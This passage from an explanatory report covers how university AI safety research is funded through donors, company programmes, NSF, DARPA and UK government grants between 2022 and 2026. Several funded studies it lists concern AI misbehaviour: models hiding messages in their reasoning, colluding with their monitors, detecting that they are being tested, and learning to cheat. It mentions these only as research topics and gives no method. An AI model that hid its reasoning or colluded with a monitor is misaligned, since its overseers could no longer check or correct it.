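| Doctoral student, federal grant | $49,000–$75,000, plus overhead | 9.5–14.5 |
| Doctoral student, donor's grant | $49,000–$75,000, plus overhead | 12–18.5 |
| Postdoctoral researcher, federal grant | at most $147,000, plus overhead | at least 4.8 |
| Postdoctoral researcher, donor's grant | at most $147,000, plus overhead | at least 6.2 |
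| Nonprofit researcher | $320,000 | about 3 |
| Company researcher | $670,000 | about 1.5 |

The comparison overstates what universities get for their money in two ways. First, the doubled salaries of company and nonprofit staff include some computing, while the university figures include none. If a professor set aside a fifth of the federal grant's research money for computing and travel, the range for students would fall to between about 7.5 and 11.5 years. Second, a first-year student is still learning to do research. A company researcher with ten years' experience and access to an unreleased model might finish in a month what takes the student a year, or might work on problems the student could not attempt. However, some students become experienced researchers, a benefit that a year of an established researcher's time does not by itself provide.

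Combining these costs with the staff numbers gives a crude comparison of spending. If McAleese's 131 university people all cost as little as the cheaper doctoral student, their groups spend about $9 million a year including overhead. If they all cost as much as a professor, the groups spend $27 million. The four companies' safety teams would cost about $60 million a year by his count of 90 people, or $250 million by Olson's count of 373. The companies would then spend roughly two to 28 times as much on safety as the university groups, or one to 14 times as much if McAleese missed half of the university researchers. Companies therefore probably spend more, but the difference could be modest or enormous. The company totals also include computing worth no more than part of staff salaries, which is probably far too low.

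### Who left, and where they went

New AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada have recently become more likely to stay in universities. The share taking jobs in industry fell from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The number going to industry hardly changed, from 280 to 288, while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. The report concludes that this challenges the story of a "brain drain". Klyman and colleagues had described such a drain two years earlier using older figures, which showed that new graduates were equally likely to choose industry or academia in 2011 and that nearly 70 percent chose industry in 2020.

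The newer figures cover AI in general, and safety researchers may behave differently. They also record only a graduate's first job, so they miss professors who later leave for companies. They don't show why the change happened. Universities may have become more attractive, or companies may have hired no more new doctorates than before while the number of graduates grew.

Of three well-known moves by professors who worked on safety, one was to a company and two were to new nonprofits. Sam Bowman went to Anthropic to work on alignment, and his university group closed. In 2024, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. His Berkeley group was still active in McAleese's 2025 table, with nine people, compared with 15 at Transluce. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit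 LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design.

By autumn 2026, some safety researchers were leaving companies, though not necessarily for universities. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and planned to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Benton argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

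A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers he had trained, and others who had learned from his work, to follow. He accepts that company employees' far greater access to information and resources is a real reason to stay. But he thinks that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making its next model easier to ship. He points people towards LawZero and similar organisations, which he says lack "time, and people like you". He has an obvious interest in recruiting for LawZero, but his appeal is still informative about nonprofits because he described people as scarce just after Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

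### Whether better grants would have kept people in universities

Ordinary grants could not have matched company pay. The two salaries that Klyman and colleagues give differ by $222,000 a year, which is more than an entire average NSF grant, even before overhead and student pay are deducted. A donor could cover the difference for a few people, but each $222,000 would otherwise pay for three or more doctoral students a year. A higher salary would also make little difference to someone who wanted to study a frontier model from the inside, which Bowman could do at Anthropic but could not have done at New York University on any grant.

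The case is stronger for professors who found nonprofits, because the grants on offer favour new organisations. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research proposals, open to academics, had a ceiling of $5 million. In September 2026 the same donor, since renamed, invited people to found AI safety organisations through Project Tailwind. According to Manifund, the programme offers $200,000 to $2 million at first, then up to $20 million, and $20 million to more than $200 million for organisations ready to expand. A professor who needs twenty engineers therefore has good reason to set up a nonprofit, even if they would be happy to stay on campus. Larger and longer university grants might change that, provided the university let the professor hire engineers quickly and pay them enough.

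Neither Steinhardt's move nor Bengio's proves that money was the reason. A founder may also want control over hiring, freedom from teaching or a staff who all work towards one goal, which a university would struggle to offer whatever its budget. If access to computing power draws researchers away, as Klyman and colleagues believe, a grant that included enough of it might keep some people whom a higher salary would not.

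Grants probably matter most to people at the start of their careers. The number of new PhD graduates entering academia rose by more than 80 percent between 2022 and 2024, although companies still paid far more, so many were willing to accept lower pay. They need a university position, but a three-year grant that might not be renewed is a poor basis for offering one. By comparison, BlueDot gives individuals up to $200,000 to switch to full-time safety or biosecurity work, and decides in 12 days on average.

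## Donors' grants to university groups

A few university groups entered 2023 with several years of donors' money already promised. The best-funded was Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy helped to launch in 2016 with $5.6 million over five years. Open Philanthropy thought an academic centre would help to establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject. In January 2021 it renewed its support for another five years, raising the yearly sum from $1.1 million to about $2.4 million. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the renewal's total value as $11,955,246, a figure updated in 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

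The renewal was worth about 12 average NSF grants a year and supported the centre for the first three years after ChatGPT's release. Few other groups received funding on that scale, but Open Philanthropy also funded smaller academic projects. An early call for alignment work on deep learning, the technique behind modern language models, led to $15.7 million in grants. Nearly all the named recipients were university professors, including David Bau at Northeastern, Roger Grosse at Toronto and Samuel Bowman at New York University.

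Open Philanthropy also ran a fellowship for doctoral students. The classes of 2019 to 2022 received about $7.5 million in total, and the 2022 class is the last listed on its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page.

### The end of FTX's money

The FTX Future Fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX's bankruptcy that November put even money already paid at risk, because American bankruptcy law allows a bankrupt company to reclaim some payments it made in the 90 days before filing. Many recipients of donations made after about August 11 had to return them.

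The effect of FTX's collapse on university groups is uncertain because the $32 million also went to nonprofits and individuals. A centre with several years of Open Philanthropy money could keep its staff. The collapse probably did more harm to professors who had expected FTX to pay for their next student, and to people about to start a group.

Open Philanthropy did not make up the loss in the following two years, at least for most technical topics. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a 2024 breakdown of the donor's grants by subject, found that Open Philanthropy was then spending 68 percent of its technical safety money on evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. Its funding for all other technical safety work fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83 percent over the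 two years.

These figures cover nonprofits as well as universities and are based mostly on grant titles. They count each grant's full value in the year it was awarded. A professor who won a three-year grant in 2022 was still spending it in 2024, so the money available to researchers fell less sharply than new awards did. Even so, professors seeking a first grant in interpretability or alignment theory had a much harder time in 2024 than in 2022, while those who could build benchmarks had a new funding opportunity.

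### The main programmes after 2022

In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. It was a joint programme with Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, contributed half or more of the money, according to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*.

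Graduate students could apply for a separate one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, $75,000 would buy 25,000 GPU-hours, enough to run the 960-hour deception-probe experiment 26 times. The award was generous for a student whose supervisor had no computing budget, but it covered only one year of a five-year doctorate.

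The AI Safety Fund, run by the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had slightly more money and a narrower purpose, mainly testing models and finding their dangerous abilities. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a later round in which reviewers chose from over 100 proposals. The winners included the University of Toronto, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Morgan State University, the nonprofit SecureBio and the company Nemesys Insights. The Illinois project tests the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, and the Toronto project studies how groups of AI models punish one another's behaviour.

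Schmidt Sciences has funded academics more consistently. Its $10 million safety programme in 2025 made 27 grants averaging about $370,000. It had two relevant calls for proposals open in spring 2026, according to *Event Recap* (2026), published by TDAI, a data science institute at Ohio State. One offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models, and the other up to $5 million or more for research on understanding and controlling the risks of frontier systems.

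Donors have also funded AI safety research outside the best-known centres, including at Ohio State. Researchers there had won two AI safety awards totalling about $592,000 from Schmidt Sciences, and more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving for work on subjects such as whether language models collude with the systems that monitor them. The university's fundraising office explained calls for proposals to faculty and kept a database of more than 800 private funding opportunities, while professors at smaller universities may have to find such calls alone.

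Open Philanthropy ran the largest open call, in 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million in five months across 21 research areas, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. A first application needed only 300 words. Graduate students could apply for themselves, for example to pay for computing for a more ambitious experiment. Professors who had never worked on safety could also apply.

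| Programme | Total | Size of awards | Universities' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10m | $100,000–$2m; student fellowships $150,000 | Share unclear; universities, nonprofits and individuals were eligible |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | Unclear | At least three universities in a later round |
| Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, 2025 | $10m | About $370,000 on average, 27 grants | Probably most, given its academic focus |
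| Open Philanthropy's technical call, 2025 | About $40m planned | $50,000–$5m | Share unclear; open to universities and nonprofits |

Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving, have made several grants to professors since the call opened. In May 2025, Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley laboratory received $2.6 million over three years to buy computing, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. In December 2025, a Canadian team received $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer and more reliable, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

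Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit FAR.AI a $12 million grant to distribute to academics and independent researchers, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page. FAR.AI considered only candidates nominated by experts, because it lacked the staff to assess open applications. One award went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley for work on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any human.

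Smaller programmes add to the total. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, gave Eugene Vinitsky about $151,000 for a project in 2024 and 2025. The Future of Life Institute funds doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers through its Vitalik Buterin fellowships, and Open Philanthropy has contributed to an NSF safety programme. Google, Microsoft and Meta also have academic programmes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) notes that Google's cover many AI topics and are not always labelled as alignment. Adding up such programmes would overstate what alignment groups received.

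### Universities' share of the largest donor's grants

The grant databases allow a rough estimate of how Open Philanthropy divided its technical funding between universities and other recipients. The sample below comes from sections of Good Ventures' *Grants Database* and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, and other parts of Open Philanthropy's grant lists. It includes grants whose title or recipient suggests technical work on testing, understanding, securing or aligning AI systems, and excludes grants for policy, forecasting, training courses and studies of AI's economic effects. A grant counts as a university's only if the database names a university as the recipient.

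| When awarded | Technical grants | To universities | Total value | Value to universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, September and October 2024 | 9 | 6 | $5.1m | $3.0m (60%) |
| About December 2024 to May 2025 | 11 | 4 | $7.0m | $3.9m (56%) |
| June 2025 | 8 | 5 | $17.6m | $6.0m (34%) |
| Whole sample | 28 | 15 | $29.8m | $13.0m (44%) |

The donor's list gave no amount for one grant, which went to the University of Texas at Austin for Scott Aaronson's work on AI safety and the theory of computation. Longterm Wiki's *Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory* lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years.

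Universities won more than half of the grants in this sample, and their median grant was $622,000, compared with $359,000 for other recipients. They received only 44 percent of the money, mainly because one $10.9 million grant went to OpenMined, a nonprofit, for secure computing that lets outsiders test language models. Without that grant, universities' share would be 69 percent.

The databases list some university money under other kinds of recipients. Daniel Kang, a professor at Illinois, appears as an individual recipient of $680,000. Two small grants for university groups went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports such groups. One of these, described in Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group*, was $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT. Counting all three as university grants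 raises the share to 46 percent.

Including a few larger grants would change the result much more. The sample misses Steinhardt's computing grant, and it ends before September 2025, when FAR.AI won $28.7 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. Adding both grants lowers the universities' share to 26 percent. Adding the $70 million that Redwood Research received over two years lowers it to about 12 percent. These are not fair estimates of the true share, since the nonprofits' grants they add are known because of their size. Even so, universities probably received well under 44 percent once the donor began making grants this large.

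The sample is a small part of the record, covering selected months in two calendar years. It includes no grants from 2022, 2023 or 2026, so it cannot show whether universities' share rose or fell over the whole period. Judging grants by their titles also produces mistakes, and Coefficient leaves some grants out of its public database.

Not all of the universities' $13.0 million was for alignment. Judging by their titles, seven of the fifteen grants, worth $7.7 million, paid for benchmarks or evaluations, including a Princeton test of how well AI can do AI research and a Minnesota test of how well it can automate legal work. Such tests can reveal dangers, but they do little to make a system do what its users intend. Critics of the donor's benchmark programme pointed out that at least two grants went to professors who were building AI agents, so the money might have helped make AI more capable.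 The other eight grants totalled $5.3 million, including $775,000 for Berkeley's InterACT Lab and $218,000 for a Maryland study of whether models can hide messages in their written reasoning.

### Why a grant may not fit a university

Most of these awards are much shorter than a doctorate, and even Steinhardt's and Aaronson's lasted only three years. The Waterloo award of $412,500, for example, leaves $375,000 after 10 percent for overhead, which would pay for one five-year doctorate at $75,000 a year. But the grant lasts only two years, so the professors would have to spend the money on two or three students at once, and each would still need three more years of support when it ended.

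Grant timing can delay hiring at universities. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer a first application within two weeks, recommended that applicants spend no more than six weeks on the full proposal, and hoped to decide about two months after that. The total of roughly four months is fast for a research grant. But the university then has to agree to the terms and set up an account, and American doctoral programmes generally admit students once a year. If the money arrives in October, a nonprofit could advertise for an engineer that week, but a new doctoral student could not start until the following autumn, when nearly half of a two-year grant period has passed.

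Donors have found ways around some of these obstacles. Open Philanthropy paid BERI $1.1 million to set up a computing cluster for the Berkeley centre and hire a part-time administrator for it, instead of sending the money through the university. At universities that waive overhead on gifts, Open Philanthropy was willing to treat a grant as a donation and send it through the gift office, which would keep overhead within the funder's 10 percent limit.

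Relying on one donor is hard to avoid. Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley centre $18.6 million through two long grants and funding for a computing cluster, or nearly $1.9 million a year over a decade. Replacing that money would take about ten average NSF grants at once. A change in a donor's priorities can also leave a whole field short of money, as happened when grants for work other than evaluations fell after 2022.

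Open Philanthropy ran calls for proposals on particular subjects and almost never funded proposals it had not asked for, so professors could not simply apply again whenever their money ran out. Those whose topics fell outside the current calls had to wait for the next one or attract the donor's attention some other way. The 2025 call was unusually broad, but the donor admitted that its 21 areas reflected what its assessors knew about and might not be the most important ones.

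### What donors say about nonprofits

The size of the grants to Redwood and FAR.AI suggests that Coefficient prefers nonprofits for its biggest projects, but it has not published a case against funding universities. The 2025 call favoured academics in one respect, by setting a higher bar for founding a new research organisation outside a university than for its other grants, but it reserved general support for non-academic bodies.

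According to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, few useful interventions were obvious when Open Philanthropy began work on AI safety in 2015, because the field was so new. The funder supported academic research, policy institutes and training to learn more and to sustain many approaches. A decade later, Berger and Oehlsen saw a severe shortage of people and infrastructure, and wanted new fields of research to meet AI's challenges "on a deadline". They still listed academic centres among the institutions worth supporting.

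A donor working to a deadline has reason to prefer an organisation that can hire twenty people this year over a professor who can admit two students next autumn. This is an inference from the donor's stated aims, not a reason it has given for turning professors down. The same concern about speed could also lead a donor to buy computing for an existing university group, as it did for Steinhardt's, whose students were already trained and could use it at once.

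### Whether company money compromises independence

Critics of company funding worry that researchers who depend on AI companies will be reluctant to criticise them. A professor hoping for another grant may avoid an awkward question without being asked to. Funding can also affect which topics are studied, even if every researcher is honest. Four of the five projects named above from the AI Safety Fund's later round test whether AI could help with cyberattacks or other serious harm, or how well people perform with its help. This work is useful, but it fits the ARM Fund's complaint that companies favour tests of dangerous abilities over subjects such as alignment theory.

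The main reply is that a company can pay for research without choosing who does it. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK government's Alignment Project. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reported that OpenAI said the money would increase the number of projects but not influence which ones won. The UK AI Security Institute oversees the selection. A professor with one of these grants therefore has little reason to please OpenAI to win the next one, though the institute might hesitate to offend a company that helps fund the grants.

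That reply is weaker for programmes run by a company or its industry body. OpenAI publicised and ran the Superalignment Fast Grants, even though Schmidt supplied much of the money. The companies have also had more control over the AI Safety Fund since their industry body took over its management. Expert reviewers can still judge proposals fairly in such programmes, and the fund's grantees can apply elsewhere.

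OpenAI's newer fellowship works more closely with outside researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) describes a programme running from September 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend, computing and mentoring from OpenAI's researchers. Fellows must produce a substantial paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI announced the programme hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. The timing gave critics grounds to see the fellowship as a public relations exercise, though a doctoral student might reasonably value the mentoring. The fellowship lasts less than five months, so it funds a short period of research rather than a university group.

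Coefficient probably has more influence over most university groups than any company does, because it gives so much more money. It too can steer research by deciding what to fund. Berger and Oehlsen respond that Coefficient deliberately supports people who disagree with it and with one another. They cite two groups it funded that reached opposing conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons. Coefficient also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own views of AI risk. These examples suggest that it tolerates disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but they are less reassuring for a professor whose topic is missing from its calls for proposals.

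## Government grants for academic safety research

Professors who can't find a donor for their topic can still apply to the government, which funds more than half of American academic research. Since 2022, the American and British governments have started programmes specifically for AI safety. The main American programme funded universities, but mostly for research on robots, vehicles and power grids. Britain's largest programme focused on alignment, but universities had to compete with nonprofits and companies for the money. The British government has probably abandoned a second round planned for 2026.

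### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

In February 2023, NSF asked for proposals on making AI systems safe. It ran the programme, described in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car. The partners planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 grants. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, supplied $5 million of the planned total.

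Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. NSF set no special limit on overhead. If a university took the usual 29 percent for overhead, an $800,000 grant would leave $568,000, or about $189,000 a year. That is enough for two or three doctoral students and considerably more than an average NSF grant leaves.

Applicants to the NSF programme had to define precisely what safety meant for their whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and provide evidence from proofs or experiments. Parts of the programme overlapped with alignment: NSF's examples of unsafe behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it invited work on inspecting a trained model's internal logic. But it excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which probably ruled out work on jailbreaks, the prompts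 people write to make a chatbot break its rules. It also excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate.

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 university projects, an average of just under $1 million each. Many concerned physical machines. Princeton planned a supervisor that would monitor robots and self-driving cars and intervene when necessary. Virginia Tech and Berkeley studied how power systems that use machine learning behave in rare emergencies. A University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving software in unusual but realistic traffic situations, find where it failed and fix the faults. Three universities led by Michigan worked on safety guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and the University of Pennsylvania had a separate project on the same subject.

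Two projects dealt much more directly with alignment. Harvard researchers proposed mathematical guarantees that generative AI, such as ChatGPT, would not stray from its intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to develop methods for checking and enforcing safety rules on AI systems that generate sequences, partly to align them with human values. If these two grants were of average size, they came to about $2 million of the $10.9 million.

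A more generous count would include some of the robotics work. Princeton's supervisor system has something in common with AI control, a branch of safety research in which one system monitors another that may be untrustworthy. Wisconsin's project on detecting data unlike a system's training data could also help with language models. Leech tried to estimate this kind of spillover.

The spillover may be small, though, because a safety guarantee for a robot usually starts with a clear list of events to prevent, such as collisions. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model that writes software or gives advice, and working out what to include is a large part of the alignment problem.

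The second round had a similar focus, with proposals due in January 2024. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists a George Mason University project on testing and repairing self-driving software in near-collisions, with a grant running from October 2024 to September 2027. NSF has since archived the programme, so it is not accepting new proposals, though existing grants will continue for a while.

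The programme's $10 million a year was about 1.4 percent of the more than $700 million that NSF invests in AI annually, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. Alignment researchers can also win ordinary NSF grants, but nobody has published a total for those. Finding them by keyword has also become harder because NSF is adopting the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, following a presidential order in September 2026. A grant that uses the term may have nothing to do with controlling systems more capable than people.

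### Fewer new grants from NSF

Professors who had to rely on NSF's ordinary grants faced more competition in 2025. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady that fiscal year, but it awarded about 20 percent fewer new grants and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. NSF itself estimated that share at 18 percent, the figure used earlier.

NSF's success rate fell from 26 to 19 percent. Roughly five of those seven percentage points came from the fall in grants, and the other two came from a rise in applications. If NSF had received 1,000 proposals the year before and funded 260, then 20 percent fewer grants would mean funding 208, or 20.8 percent of the same number of proposals. For the rate to reach 19 percent, the number of proposals would also have to rise to about 1,095.

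The budget held steady while the number of new grants fell, which suggests that each grant took up more money. Allen and Taufer conclude that funding is shifting to fewer, larger projects at the universities best equipped to run them. Paying several years of a grant at once would also reduce the number of new grants, because it uses up more of that year's budget without making the project any larger.

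Research spending also became more unequal across university computing departments. In the latest year of a survey of 57 American departments, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. Only about six departments were above the 90th percentile, so a few large awards could account for much of that 60 percent rise.

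This could help or hurt alignment groups. Several of the best known are at wealthy universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, whose departments are well placed to win large grants. But a department's total may rise because of, say, a new quantum computing centre, without any more money going to alignment research. The change is more clearly bad for new professors at less wealthy universities. One NSF scheme had supported early-career computing faculty outside the traditional research universities, but its latest call is now archived and inactive.

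### AI Forge

In June 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched a programme of university research on AI for national security. It covers AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Interpretability and control are closer to alignment than most of the earlier NSF projects were, and the earlier programme had excluded research on adversarial robustness.

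Defence and intelligence officials agreed with representatives of frontier AI companies on 15 research challenges, which the agencies will revisit every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, is a close partner. Universities lead the projects, and NSF says they will be able to use companies' models and computing.

*About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, explains how universities apply. A university sends a five-page abstract to Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the programme. A Governing Council invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a contract with each winning university, and the team has 12 months to do the work before demonstrating its results to the council.

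The consultancy EverGlade reported that DARPA expected awards of roughly $750,000 to $3 million or more. In the first cycle the limit was $1.5 million, including staff and overhead but not cloud computing. An award of that size is nearly eight times what an average NSF grant pays in a year, but it lasts only one year. It therefore suits a group that already has postdoctoral researchers and engineers much better than one that would have to recruit doctoral students.

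The DARPA programme allows each university to submit only one abstract per cycle, so Berkeley's safety researchers would have to combine their ideas, choose between them, or join teams led by other universities. The professors in charge must be American citizens or permanent residents. Foreign students may take part, but they need government approval before the Pitch Day stage, which could seriously complicate an application from a group with many international students. DARPA also wants winners to release their work under permissive open-source licences, which should suit academics who want others to use it.

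In late August, the website for DARPA's AI Forge programme showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. The first cycle had already closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the next had no date. In late October, DARPA still named no winners on its programme page and said it would set up the forum of universities, companies and agencies in the future. The programme may become an important source of money for interpretability and control research, but it is too new to have eased any shortage between 2023 and 2025.

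### Britain's first safety grants

The UK's AI Security Institute, mainly known for testing frontier models, also gives grants to outside researchers. Its first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, paid for research on protecting public services, infrastructure and society from failures or misuse of AI. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that universities, businesses and nonprofits submitted over 300 applications. More than 150 reviewers narrowed these to 82, and the institute chose 20 after advice from an expert panel. Each project received up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million.

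Universities led 17 of the 20 projects. The other three leaders were the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the medical technology company Newton's Tree, and the Health and Safety Executive's research centre.

Few of the university projects were about alignment. Queen Mary University of London studied risks to workers, Glasgow and Edinburgh studied the privacy problems of AI in wearable devices, and Ulster University studied AI in judges' decisions. The closest to alignment was probably an Oxford project by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang on how AI should handle hard choices, where neither option is better but the two are not equal. Several others examined how AI agents behave when they cooperate or compete. Most of the scheme's projects, and possibly most of its money, went to universities, but an alignment group would have had little to apply for.

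In March 2025 the institute opened a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, for universities and nonprofits. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, with an emphasis on security and misuse, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Applicants start with a short expression of interest and should get a final decision within about ten weeks, compared with the roughly four months Open Philanthropy allowed for in its 2025 call. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report progress. A large university can easily cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but a small nonprofit may struggle to.

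### The Alignment Project

The institute's third scheme was much larger and dealt directly with alignment. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million) from a coalition of governments, companies and donors. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy was the biggest donor, but it was concentrating on evaluations at the time.

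The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced its first 60 projects. According to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a British government announcement, the projects were in eight countries and OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences also contributed, so only part of the £27 million was government money.

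Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000, or about $600,000. The median for universities in the sample of Open Philanthropy grants was similar, at $622,000. Winners could also receive cloud computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers.

The project was open to universities, nonprofits and companies, as AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains. Its winners included all sorts of institutions:

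| Recipient | Type of institution | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Universities | Economic theory of how to design rules and incentives for AI systems |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | University | Making the results of training more predictable |
| LawZero | Nonprofit | An AI system that is safe by design |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Research institute | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them |

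The first three examples come from the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and the fourth from an announcement by the ELLIS Institute (2026). The ELLIS grant supports five full-time researchers for two years. Other recipients include Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford engineering professor, according to Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. These examples are too few to estimate universities' share of the money, but they include professors at some of the richest American universities. By then NSF had stopped taking proposals for its own safety programme, so a fund led by the British government was paying for American academic alignment research.

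Many of these professors had not previously led alignment groups. The institute chose projects that would bring in ideas from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. This probably increased the number of academics working on alignment. But the grants helped existing groups less than the total suggests, because a grant to a Yale economist, for example, does not help a Berkeley alignment professor keep a student.

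The Canadian part of the Alignment Project was small, funding four researchers through the research programme that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs for the country's AI safety institute. Two of them, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, each received $165,000 (presumably in Canadian dollars) for one year, with an option for a second, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta AI institute where they are fellows. Kong is studying models that learn to cheat or drift from their original purpose, and Jiang is studying failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them.

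Government support for LawZero, a single nonprofit, totals more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, over five times the roughly $36 million that the Alignment Project divided among 60 recipients. Like Coefficient Giving, governments have given some of their largest sums to new organisations outside universities.

The British government said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. By mid-August applications were closed, and the AI Security Institute wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who had missed the first round, or won a one-year grant in it, therefore could not count on another. The NSF's safety programme had ended after two rounds. The British and US governments have both funded safety research at universities, but neither has yet provided a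 regular programme that a group could plan a five-year doctorate around.

### The £60 million laboratories

In June 2026 UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced up to £60 million for two new AI laboratories. This is the country's largest recent grant for university AI research. It is easily mistaken for safety funding, but the laboratories have other aims. One, led by University College London, will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. The other, led by Oxford, will look for ways for AI to learn without huge central data centres.

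The laboratories may not receive the full amount. Each receives about £8 million at first, and UKRI planned to release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. Computer Weekly reported that the funding would run for six years, which would give each laboratory an average of £5 million per year if all of it is released.

Safety is not among the main aims of either laboratory. Jakob Foerster, who leads the Oxford laboratory, hopes to make AI "better aligned with human needs", but he lists this alongside efficiency and openness. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026) mentions AI safety only as one of the university's existing strengths. Some of the research may help with alignment, since a new training method could be easier to understand or control, but it could also make AI more capable without making it safer. Adding the £60 million to the Alignment Project's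 £27 million would more than triple the apparent size of British alignment funding, mostly by counting research with other goals.

### Success rates

Both of the British schemes that published figures rejected more than nine applications in ten:

| Programme | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, all fields, fiscal year 2025 | NSF-wide figure | 19% |
| Alignment Project | 60 ÷ more than 800 | Below 7.5% |
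| Systemic Safety Grants | 20 ÷ more than 300 | Below 6.7% |
| Department of Energy's Genesis Mission | 278 ÷ more than 5,000 | Below 5.6% |

The last programme, which supports the use of AI in science, is included for comparison. Its figures come from the University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team* (2026), which describes a winning project on stronger materials. The programme's success rate was even lower than those of the British safety schemes, so a new and well-publicised AI programme can attract a very large number of applications whether or not it concerns safety.

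Success rates also depend on the stage at which applications are counted. Professors applying to NSF normally write a full proposal before any decision is made. For its safety programme, NSF wanted a project description of up to 15 pages, with separate sections on the system, the safety plan and how the researchers would test it. The Alignment Project asked for a full application only from the 101 applicants on its shortlist, and 60 of them won, a success rate of 59 percent. Its grants were therefore much harder to win than NSF's if one counts first enquiries, but much easier if one counts full proposals. In the Systemic Safety Grants, 20 of the 82 shortlisted applications succeeded, or 24 percent.

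### Why rejections say little about a shortage of money

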